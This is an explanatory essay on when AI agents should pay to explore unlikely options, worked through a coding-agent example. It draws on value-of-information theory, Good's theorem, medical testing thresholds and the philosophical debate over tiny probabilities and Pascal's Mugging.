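# When AI agents should explore unlikely paths: probability thresholds, costs and permission

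## What is costly exploration, and which probability matters?

Costly exploration means spending time, money or another resource to learn about an option before choosing or rejecting it. A doctor does this by ordering a scan, and a company does it by running a pilot project. Within a single job, software agents built on large language models now decide many times whether to explore an option, and often it is one they will probably reject.

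Suppose a coding agent has to stop a program from crashing when two people save the same file at once. It can add a lock that makes the second person wait. It might instead be able to rewrite the storage code so that nobody waits, but this works only if an old database has a feature missing from its manual. To the developer who assigned the job, the lock is worth 60 points. The rewrite is worth 100 if it works and 20 if it fails, because the agent would then have to undo the damage and install the lock late. The agent can first build a small trial version to find out whether the feature exists, which lowers the value of the final result by 4 points. So it can install the lock immediately, start the rewrite immediately, or build the trial version and then choose.

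### Agents and exploratory steps

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents as autonomous software systems that have goals, perceive their environment, make and act on decisions, and learn from experience. A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results.

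Some of those steps advance the task and others mainly reveal something. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio drew this distinction in 1994, and *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. In the paper's example, turning one face of a Rubik's Cube changes the puzzle, while rotating the whole cube only changes which side the player can see. An exploratory step, like the rotation, is an action that an agent takes mainly for what it reveals. It may fetch missing evidence (a search, a question to the user) or rearrange evidence the agent already has, as when it sorts a jumbled error log by time. It may also create new evidence by provoking a response, as the trial version of the rewrite does, or as an agent in a simulated laboratory does when it builds a circuit to see whether an unknown material conducts electricity.

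The two are hard to separate in practice because the same command can serve either purpose, so the action alone doesn't show which one was intended. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language-model agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, and classified actions using what the players said or wrote while playing. In the agents' successful runs, 11.9% of actions only gathered information, 57.1% only pursued a goal, and 30.5% did both. The human figures were 9.1%, 47.2% and 28.4%. Much exploration therefore happens during ordinary work, which is why the definition needs the word "mainly".

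An agent commits when it stops gathering information and acts on one option. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, built a small task around this decision. An agent has to answer a question from a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations, or whether to skip a header row. It can take a penalty to run a test that reveals one of these facts, or it can write code based on a guess and see the result. The task ends when it submits an answer.

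Machine learning researchers also use "exploration" for what a system tries out during training. A failed attempt in training can still improve the model for every later task. During a task the model normally stays fixed, so a discovery survives only in the agent's notes and working record, and the user pays for the exploration. The question of how likely a path must be to be worth exploring is mainly about exploration during a task, though training affects how well an agent handles it. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, reward exploratory actions in training according to how much they could improve later decisions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares training methods by giving agents a separate budget for looking around before they start work; agents with only ordinary task training mostly gained little from that budget or did worse. *DORA Explorer* (2026) has a running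 agent generate several candidate actions at each step and sample among them, without changing its training.

### Expected value, beliefs and the horizon

*The Theory of Value and the Science of Decision a Summary*, a paper from operations research, defines the expected value of a course of action as the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. If the coding agent gives the rewrite a 30% chance of working, its expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. That is less than the lock's 60, so an agent that had to choose at once should install the lock. Whether it should first spend 4 points on the trial is a separate question, because after the trial it can choose the rewrite if the rewrite works and the lock if it doesn't.

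The 30% is a prior probability, the one an agent holds before making an observation. The posterior probability is what remains after the observation. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that searches a company's old orders for a missing specification, and their model shows how the one turns into the other. Let *p* be the prior probability that the specification is in the records, and let α be the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

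*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

An agent should lower its confidence after each failed search. With *p* at 60% and α at one half, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the probability that the specification is there drops to 43%, and the next search has a 21% chance of success. After a second failure, these probabilities fall to 27% and 14%.

All of this assumes that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often things actually happen. For example, about 30% of the ideas that a well-calibrated agent gives a 30% chance will work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after tasks. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. An agent like that could follow a perfect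 rule for exploring and still make bad choices, because the probabilities it used were wrong.

What a stated confidence refers to also matters. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that it should track the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far, because a long task has many valid routes and it is often unclear whether a single step was correct. That probability helps an agent decide when to call for help, but it doesn't compare paths. The coding agent could be 95% sure of finishing the job with the lock and have no idea whether the rewrite would work.

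The horizon is the number of later decisions in which the agent can use a discovery. If the crash is the final item on the developer's list, the agent will never need its knowledge of the database again. If forty more storage problems follow, one trial may help with many of them.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

People who call a path "unlikely" usually mean that it is probably not the better option. In the coding example, the probability that the rewrite is better equals the probability that it works, since it yields 100 if it works and 20 if it fails, compared with 60 for the other option.

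The probability that investigating will change the choice is a different number, and it depends on what the agent would have done otherwise. Suppose the trial always gives the right answer. If the rewrite has a 30% chance of working, the agent would have installed the lock, so the trial changes its choice 30% of the time, and the two probabilities are equal here. At 90%, the rewrite has an expected value of 92, and the agent would have started it without a trial. Only a negative result would change that choice, and that happens 10% of the time. A trial on the wrong version of the database would not change the choice in either case if its results had no bearing on the real one.

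There is also the probability that the investigation itself does harm. If the agent runs its trial on the live customer database, it may corrupt records. A high chance that the rewrite is better does not lower this risk, but working on a private copy does.

An unlikely path can be worth checking. Suppose an agent is about to start a ten-hour computation, and there is a 5% chance that a colleague has already saved the result in a shared folder. Checking takes one minute and saves an average of 30 minutes (5% of 600). A likely path can also be pointless to investigate. An agent may be 90% sure that one software library is faster than another, but if the project's licence rules allow only the first, the agent will use it whatever a speed test shows.

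De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give the exact condition. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it, without yet subtracting the cost of observing. They prove that this value is positive if and only if the observation has some chance of making a currently best action no longer best. Their example has two possible states of the world and these payoffs (plus a fourth action that pays nothing in either state):

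| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 |

If *p* is the probability of state 2, the expected payoffs are 3(1 − *p*) for A, 2 for B and 2.5*p* for C. A is therefore best when *p* is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 4/5, and C when it is above 4/5.

Action C is the right one only in state 2. At *p* = 0.2 it is an unlikely winner, and an agent choosing now would take A and expect 2.4. If it could learn the state first, it would get 3 with probability 0.8 and 2.5 with probability 0.2, an average of 2.9, so the information is worth 0.5. At *p* = 0.7, C will probably turn out to be the right action, but B still has the higher expected payoff. Give the agent a weak test that moves *p* to either 0.65 or 0.75. B stays on top both times, and the test is worth nothing. (A test that revealed the state for certain would be worth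 0.65 here, so the trouble is the weakness of the test.)

Repeating a test can be just as useless. The economics text *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes a case in which a second independent observation adds no value to the first. If a crash has two equally likely causes and a test points to the true one 80% of the time, an agent that runs the test once picks the right cause 80% of the time. If it runs the test twice, the results agree on the right cause 64% of the time and conflict 32% of the time. When they conflict, the agent can only guess, which adds 16 percentage points and brings its accuracy back to 80%. The second run changes the agent's beliefs without improving its decision. A third run, with a majority vote, would raise accuracy to about 90%.

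### What an exploratory step costs

Computation is the most obvious cost, and it grows faster than the number of steps because the model processes the accumulated history again at each call. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol on software tasks at different settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much computation a model uses. On the tasks it solved at every setting, going from low to extra-high effort roughly doubled the average number of calls, from 14.7 to 28.4, and more than tripled the average charge for input text, from $0.17 to $0.60.

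Tools can add their own fees, though these may be small. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5's web searches cost $0.94 for one whole set of tasks and $5.80 for another.

Delay can cost far more than either. At the highest effort level they tested, Sun and colleagues put the average bill for those software tasks at $1.24 each. When they added the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, the cost rose to $4.62, 73% of which was the user's time. That estimate assumes the user does nothing else while the agent runs, which is often false, but it also leaves out the time that tools take to run.

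An agent can sometimes avoid a search by asking the user, but this takes the user's attention. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, say that counting questions is too crude a measure of that effort. Their effort score adds one unit for every question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent didn't need to ask. An agent doesn't need to ask customers to confirm the only order they have, but it does need to ask whether they would accept a replacement, because only they know. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges agreed with the score 75% of the time about which took more effort. Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the effort score by 36–73%, and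 the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions.

Exploration also takes time that could go to other work. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent cannot search and work in the same period. Exploration can also delay other agents, because when one agent asks the human a question it could have answered itself, another may have to wait for an answer that only the human can give.

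Harm to other people is the hardest cost to put on the same scale as the others. The cost formula in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) adds up delay, spending and tokens (the units of text that a model processes), with a separate penalty for irreversible side effects. Liu and colleagues, in *Before Agents Decide*, note that a single cost figure is shorthand for several costs, and that privacy and safety may work better as constraints. A large enough gain can justify risking a stranger's data if harm is counted as a cost, but not if avoiding harm is a constraint. The 4 points in the coding example cover computation, fees and the developer's time for a trial on a private copy of the database, where the risk to anyone else is close to zero.

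## How likely must a path be to deserve investigation?

A path deserves investigation when the information it would yield is worth more than the resources needed to get it. For the coding agent, this is true whenever the rewrite has between a 10% and 90% chance of working.

Suppose that the trial version always shows correctly whether the rewrite will work, and let *p* be the probability that it will. If the agent installs the lock immediately, the developer gets 60. If it starts the rewrite immediately, the expected value is 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 80*p*. If it builds the trial version first, it pays 4 and then picks the rewrite if the rewrite works and the lock if it doesn't, which gives

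100*p* + 60(1 − *p*) − 4 = 56 + 40*p*.

The trial reduces the payoff by 4 whatever it finds, but with probability *p* it uncovers an option worth 100 instead of 60, an improvement of 40. Its expected payoff is therefore 56 + 40*p*, which is more than the 60 from locking in when *p* is above 4/40, or 0.10.

The trial beats an unchecked rewrite when 56 + 40*p* is more than 20 + 80*p*, which is true when *p* is below 0.90. The trial helps by preventing a failed rewrite, which would leave the developer with 20 instead of 60. It prevents that loss of 40 with probability 1 − *p*, so once failure is less than 10% likely, the expected saving is smaller than the 4 points lost by running the trial.

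| Chance that the rewrite works | Install the lock now | Start the rewrite now | Build the trial, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 24 | 58 |
| 10% | 60 | 28 | 60 |
| 30% | 60 | 44 | 68 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 76 |
| 90% | 60 | 92 | 92 |
| 95% | 60 | 96 | 94 |

In general, let *c* be the cost of investigating, *g* the gain over the default if the alternative works, and *l* the loss against the default if it fails. The lower threshold probability is then *c*/*g*, and the upper one is 1 − *c*/*l*.

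There are two thresholds because a trial helps only if it changes the agent's choice, and without a trial the agent would switch from the lock to the rewrite at 50%, where 20 + 80*p* equals 60. (In general, the switch comes at *l*/(*g* + *l*).) The lower threshold is for deciding whether to look into a long shot, and the upper one is for deciding whether to double-check a near-certainty.

The calculation assumes that the agent has only one alternative to the default, uses the discovery once, and harms nobody by investigating. The thresholds change if any of these assumptions is false.

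### When no probability justifies looking

Before subtracting its cost, the trial is worth 40*p* points when *p* is below 50% and 40(1 − *p*) when it is above. This value peaks at 20 points when *p* is 50%, where the agent has no idea which plan is better. As the cost rises, the thresholds move towards 50%. At a cost of 10 the agent should investigate if *p* is between 25% and 75%, and at 16 only if it is between 40% and 60%. At 20 the range shrinks to 50% alone, and above 20 the agent should not build the trial at any *p*. In general, the highest cost at which the trial can be worthwhile is *gl*/(*g* + *l*).

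The interval also narrows when failure does little damage. Suppose the agent could easily undo a failed rewrite, leaving the developer with 55 points. The loss *l* would then be 5, and the upper threshold would fall from 90% to 1 − 4/5, or 20%. The lower threshold would stay at 10%. An agent that gives the rewrite a 30% chance should now start it without a trial, because a trial would use 4 points, almost as many as the 5 lost if the rewrite failed.

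Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived formulas for two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

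Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. A patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying soon if untreated, and a 2% chance if given drugs that prevent clotting. The drugs also carry a 1% risk of fatal bleeding for a patient who has no clot. Compared with no treatment, the drugs therefore raise survival by 8 percentage points for a patient with a clot and lower it by 1 point for a patient without one. Venography, an X-ray examination of the veins, almost certainly shows whether there is a clot, but Habbema assumes that it kills 0.2% of patients. The lower threshold is therefore 0.2/8, or 2.5%, and the upper one is 1 − 0.2/1, or 80%.

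A patient with a 3% chance of a clot should have the test, even though it will find no clot 97 times out of 100 and carries a small risk of death. The threshold for testing is this low because a missed clot is eight times as dangerous as needless treatment. For the same reason, a doctor without a test should treat any patient whose chance of a clot is above 11%.

### Tests that can be wrong

A trial version may fail because of a mistake in the trial itself, or succeed on a small sample but miss a problem that appears later. Suppose the trial gives a positive result for 80% of the rewrites that would work and for 10% of those that wouldn't. The agent plans to start the rewrite after a positive result and install the lock after a negative one.

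Compared with installing the lock immediately, this plan gains 40 points when the rewrite works and the trial detects it, which has probability 0.8*p*. It loses 40 points when the rewrite doesn't work but the trial comes out positive, which has probability 0.1(1 − *p*). It always costs 4. The plan breaks even when

0.8 × 40*p* = 4 + 0.1 × 40(1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (4 + 0.1 × 40) / (0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 40) = 8/36 ≈ 0.22.

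The errors have more than doubled the lower threshold, from 10% to 22%. They also reduce the upper threshold, from 90% to about 73%, because a false negative now makes the agent abandon a rewrite that would have worked. If *s* is the chance that the test detects a good path and *f* is the chance of a false positive, the thresholds are

lower: (*c* + *fl*) / (*sg* + *fl*)

upper: ((1 − *f*)*l* − *c*) / ((1 − *f*)*l* + (1 − *s*)*g*).

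Part of this shift would remain even if the trial were free. A good rewrite is eight times as likely as a bad one to produce a positive result (80% against 10%), so a positive result multiplies the odds that the rewrite works by eight. The agent needs at least even odds to prefer the rewrite to the lock. If the odds start below 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%, the agent would install the lock even after a positive result, so the trial is worthless. By the same reasoning, the trial is worthless if the probability starts above 82%, because the agent would choose the rewrite even after a negative result.

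de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe this method for tuberculosis tests, and warn that a test with a real cost or risk may not be worth doing even inside the limits it gives. In the coding example, the 4-point cost narrows the range from 11–82% to 22–73%.

Statisticians call the value of a perfect test the expected value of perfect information, and the value of an imperfect one the expected value of sample information. At *p* = 30%, perfect information is worth 12 points to the coding agent and the noisy trial is worth 6.8. Subtracting the 4 points for running a trial leaves a net gain of 8 points from a perfect trial and 2.8 from the noisy one.

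An agent can also use the value of perfect information to rule out an investigation quickly, because no test can be worth more. At *p* = 5%, that value is 2 points, so the agent can reject a 4-point trial without estimating how often the trial would be wrong.

A small change in price can decide whether a noisy test is ever worth using. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated when to test patients with fever for malaria in rural Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, malaria caused about 25% of fevers in patients aged five or over. When the researchers counted only deaths, testing was worthwhile if the probability of malaria was between 3% and 61%, so a nurse should test these patients. They then added the costs of the test and the drugs, and valued each death averted at €3,150. With these included, a test costing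 more than €0.64 was not worth doing at any probability, and the real test cost €0.71.

The study's recommendation for these patients depended on the drug. With the standard treatment, at €2 per patient, a nurse should treat only if the chance of malaria was above 52.5%, so these patients should get neither the test nor the drug. With an older combination at €0.14, the threshold fell to 10.3%, so treating everyone without a test was a reasonable alternative.

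### Why free information should help, and when it doesn't

The method of estimating a test's value before running it took shape in the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer developed techniques for applying utility and subjective probability to practical sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch a manufacturer should inspect.

Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966) showed that the value of information depends on what the decision-maker can do with it, as well as on how much uncertainty it removes. His example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. With the probabilities he chose, learning the rivals' lowest bid is worth 27 times as much as learning its own costs, because the company could then bid just below its rivals, while knowing its exact costs would change its bid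 only a little.

In a three-page note of 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that when gathering information uses no time or other resources, gathering it before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A gambler can work out a horse's chances from the jockey's name alone, or from the jockey's name and much other evidence. Both calculations may be correct for the evidence they use, so Ayer's puzzle was why the gambler should bet on the one that uses more.

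Good's proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent that chooses now must take one option and live with it, whatever the observation would have shown. An agent that looks first can take a different option after each result. If the possible results are *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and *U*(*a* | *e*ₖ) is the expected utility of option *a* once the agent has seen result *e*ₖ, then

Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) maxₐ *U*(*a* | *e*ₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) *U*(*a* | *e*ₖ).

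The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. If the trial is perfect and free, and the rewrite has a 30% chance of working, the left side is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, and the right side is 60, the value of the lock.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. Citizens' total income will be at least as high under a government that picks the best tax scheme for each state as under one that must impose a single scheme nationwide, because the first government could still choose the same scheme everywhere.

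Others had found versions of the argument earlier. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes a two-page manuscript from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a proof. Torsell credits Janina Hosiasson with a closely related argument in 1931. L. J. Savage included a form of the theorem in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes Savage's one-line explanation that "the person is free to ignore the observation."

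The theorem's most obvious assumption is that the information is free. Ahmed and Salow take this to mean no cost in money, time or lost opportunities, and Good's wording covers the cost of both collecting and using the evidence. Every page a language-model agent reads has some cost, so the theorem never applies to these agents exactly. It guarantees only that the value of information is at least zero before costs. At *p* = 5%, a perfect trial is worth 2 points and costs 4, so an agent that runs it loses 2 points on average.

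The observation must also leave the options and their payoffs unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. He assures Abbott that he knows it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.

Something similar could happen to the coding agent. Suppose building the trial converts some files to a new format, which makes the lock harder to install afterwards and reduces its value from 60 to 50. Even if the trial is perfect and has no other drawback, it gives the agent 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which is less than the original 60 whenever *p* is below 20%. With the 4-point deduction for the trial included, the conversion raises the lower threshold from 10% to 28%. Running the trial on a private copy avoids this increase.

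Sometimes learning a fact changes the payoff. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but can find out who the villain is before choosing. Finding out spoils the novel, so the reader ends up with the biography.

Good's theorem also assumes the agent knows in advance that it will interpret the result correctly and then choose the best option. Suppose an agent gives the rewrite a 5% chance and can run the noisy trial without losing any points. A positive result should raise its estimate to about 30%, which is still too low to justify the rewrite. If the agent treats a positive result as proof and starts the rewrite anyway, it gains 40 points with probability 4% and loses 40 with probability 9.5%, so running the trial leaves it 2.2 points worse off on average.

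*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result for decision-makers who consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected value across that range. Free information can make them worse off only if the rules force them to act on it.

The guarantee can also fail because of other people. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists among the theorem's conditions that the agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. This condition often fails when others react. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players each earn 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If one player learns the state and the other knows she has, the uninformed player switches to a safer move. The informed player's payoff then falls to at most 1.5, so she would do better to refuse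 the information. For the same reason, a used-car seller may behave differently if they know that a company inspected the car before making an offer.

Some of the remaining exceptions are more contested. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions, where a glance tells the viewer only that the hand is within one position of where it really points. If it points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the viewer bets on "even" and loses. If it points to an even position, the viewer bets on "odd" and loses, so looking always leads to the losing bet. The example works only if viewers cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance gave them, because otherwise they could work out the position from the range. Some philosophers deny that people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that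 the question is open.

### How errors in the estimated gain move the threshold

The formula for the lower threshold divides by the gain, which is the difference between two estimates, so a modest error in either estimate can change the threshold a lot. If a working rewrite is worth 90 instead of 100, its value is 10% lower but the gain is 25% lower, so the threshold for a perfect trial rises by a third.

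| Value of a working rewrite | Gain over the lock | Lower threshold, perfect trial | Lower threshold, noisy trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 40% | 67% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 90 | 30 | 13% | 29% |
| 100 | 40 | 10% | 22% |
| 120 | 60 | 7% | 15% |
| 140 | 80 | 5% | 12% |

An agent that gives the rewrite a 30% chance of working should build the noisy trial only if a working rewrite is worth more than about 88. It should build the trial if the value is 90, for example, but not if it is 80. With a perfect trial, the agent should investigate at either value.

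When the agent is unsure of the gain, it should average the possible gains and then calculate the threshold. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be 10 or 70. The average is 40, so the threshold for a perfect trial is still 10%. If the agent instead calculated a threshold for each gain (40% and 6%) and averaged those, it would get 23% and skip many worthwhile trials.

Medical thresholds vary similarly with the values assumed. Habbema's 11% threshold for treating a possible clot without a test assumes that the benefit of treating a real clot is eight times the risk of treating a healthy patient. If that ratio could be anywhere from 15 to 5, the threshold could be anywhere from 6% to 16%. Habbema advises trusting the calculation when the probability of a clot is outside that range and letting other considerations decide when it is within it. For children under five in Burkina Faso, Bisoffi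 and colleagues found that the threshold for treating malaria without a test was 1.1% when they valued a death averted at €3,150, and 5.4% at €525. In the rainy season, malaria was the cause in 63% of children with a fever, so treatment without a test was justified at either value. In the dry season the figure was 3.2%, so it was justified only at the higher value.

People's intuitive thresholds can be much further off. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked health workers how likely tuberculosis must be before they would treat it. Most answers were between 20% and 50%, while calculations from the benefits and harms of treatment gave about 2–3%. The health workers' estimates of those benefits and harms were close to those in the medical literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the estimates into a threshold.

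One explanation is that clinicians regret a death caused by their treatment more than one that treatment could have prevented. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the workers' intuitive threshold was 52.5%, which left most of the gap unexplained. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) includes regret in the threshold formulas. In its model, a doctor who relies entirely on intuition has no use for a test, because a test works by changing a probability and this doctor doesn't use probabilities.

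Mistakes near the threshold usually do little harm, but for a single decision, underestimating the gain can do more damage than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose a perfect trial uses 4 points of resources and the true gain is 40 points, so the correct threshold is 10%. An agent that thinks the gain is 80 will use a threshold of 5% and run some trials that aren't worthwhile. The worst of these loses 2 points on average, and even a larger overestimate can't make the loss on one trial exceed 4 points. An agent that thinks the gain is 20 will use a threshold of 20% and can miss up to 4 points by skipping a trial. If it thinks the gain is only 8, its threshold will be 50% and it can miss up to 16. However, an agent that overestimates the gain from every idea will use resources on a trial each time.

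## Is there a probability too small to act on?

The lower threshold is the cost of investigating divided by the gain, so it approaches zero as the gain grows. For a trial that costs 4 points, the threshold is 10% when the gain is 40 points, 0.1% when the gain is 4,000, and one in a million when the gain is 4 million. Suppose the coding agent finds an anonymous forum post claiming that a hidden database setting would prevent every storage fault the company will ever have. The agent is nearly sure that the claim is false. Under this formula, it should still run the trial if it puts the gain high enough, so anyone could waste its time by promising a large enough gain.

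Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's Mugging. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes a stranger who asks for a small sum of money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. Someone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be should pay if the promise is large enough, unless their trust in the stranger falls as fast as the promise grows.

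The St. Petersburg game is an older puzzle about unlikely outcomes. A casino flips a fair coin until it lands on heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, although half of all games pay only $2. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the game, thought players should treat its very unlikely endings as impossible.

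### Two arguments for ignoring tiny chances

Bernoulli's answer has two prominent modern defenders. Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), holds that a rational agent may ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), holds that a rational agent should ignore them.

Smith argues that real decision-makers lack the time and computing power to assign perfectly precise probabilities, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error. Under every theory, an agent may ignore an outcome whose probability is exactly zero. Once a margin of error is allowed, the agent must also be permitted to ignore an outcome whose probability is very close to zero. This seems reasonable for a software agent, which will rarely have enough evidence to tell a probability of one in a million from one in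 ten million.

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that the argument proves too much. If agents may ignore anything below some small probability ε, that rule needs its own margin of error, so they may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Wilkinson also points out that Smith's preferred version is quite mild. When a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, Smith's cut-off can sit below the least likely of them. This version can handle the St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes, but it doesn't permit the coding agent to ignore the forum post.

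Monton argues that people live only once, so nobody makes enough choices for tiny probabilities to average out. This undermines a common defence of expected value, which is that an agent that follows it will do best on average over a very large number of choices. An agent that gives up 4 points for each of 1,000 one-in-a-million chances has a 99.9% chance of losing all 4,000 points. Monton concludes that people who maximise expected utility can end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

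Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves, but less when they make moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and across all of them even very long shots sometimes succeed. A language model could fit either case. The company that runs it may use it for millions of tasks, so its gains and losses can average out, but a developer who uses it for one project pays for the failed trials and will probably never see a success.

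### Wilkinson's case for long shots

Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a certain modest gain if the prize is large enough. Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence, and cites experiments in which people treated a 1% chance as if it were zero. Many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

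One of Wilkinson's arguments, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead, reaches the fanatical conclusion in small steps. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with probability 0.999999² seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet each step seemed like an improvement. Wilkinson accepts that an opponent can reject one of the steps, which may seem less strange than accepting the conclusion.

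His strongest argument concerns what an agent would think if it learned more. He imagines someone who cares about the total value in the world, past and future, and is very unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. This person rejects fanaticism, and so prefers a small sure benefit to a tiny chance of an enormous one. The sure benefit can raise the world's total value to a given level only if the rest of the world's value falls just short of that level, while the long shot has a small chance of doing so however far short it falls. If the uncertainty about the past is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot is more likely to reach any given level, so on almost any theory this person should now prefer it. But they know in advance that if they learned exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was, they would go back to preferring the sure benefit, whatever they found.

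A fanatic has the same trouble with the St. Petersburg game. Suppose someone who follows expected value can choose between a free ticket for one game and a ticket for a second, separate game with a $1 fee. They prefer the first because the games are otherwise identical. Once they learn what the first ticket pays, they will prefer the second, because every prize is finite and the unplayed game still has an infinite expected value. They know in advance that any result would change their mind. Kosonen therefore finds that principles Wilkinson relies on can be used to argue that fanaticism is false. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends a related argument against two critics, and the dispute remains open. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out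 only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

A coding agent can avoid most of this dispute because the solutions it could find have limited value. If no solution could be worth more than 1,000 points above the lock, a 4-point trial is never worth running when its chance of success is below 0.4%. Wilkinson objects to a ceiling on moral value because saving one more life should count just as much however many others are saved, but he accepts that a person's hundredth dollar can be worth less than their first.

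Another solution also lets the agent keep using expected value. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) argues that an agent can discount a striking long shot if refusing it leaves open many equally good long shots that nobody has mentioned. The hidden setting might prevent every future fault, but so might some other setting that the agent would have time to find if it ignored the post. This argument works only if the agent has no evidence favouring either setting.

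### What goes wrong with a fixed cut-off

Defenders of a cut-off disagree widely about where to put it. According to Kosonen, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because he took that to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason, and Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. For a 4-point trial, Buffon's cut-off would overrule the formula only when the gain was above 40,000 points, and Monton's only when it was above 8 quadrillion, so neither would affect many decisions about software.

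A cut-off high enough to matter in ordinary work causes a different problem, because it can rule out every idea in a group that probably contains a good one. Suppose the coding agent has a hundred independent ideas for replacing the lock. Each has a 1% chance of working, a working one is worth 40 points more than the lock, and a reliable check uses up 0.1 points. If the agent ignores everything below 2%, it will check none of them, even though the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that checks them one by one and stops at the first success will, on average, gain 25.4 points from the replacement and lose 6.3 to checking, for a net gain of about 19.

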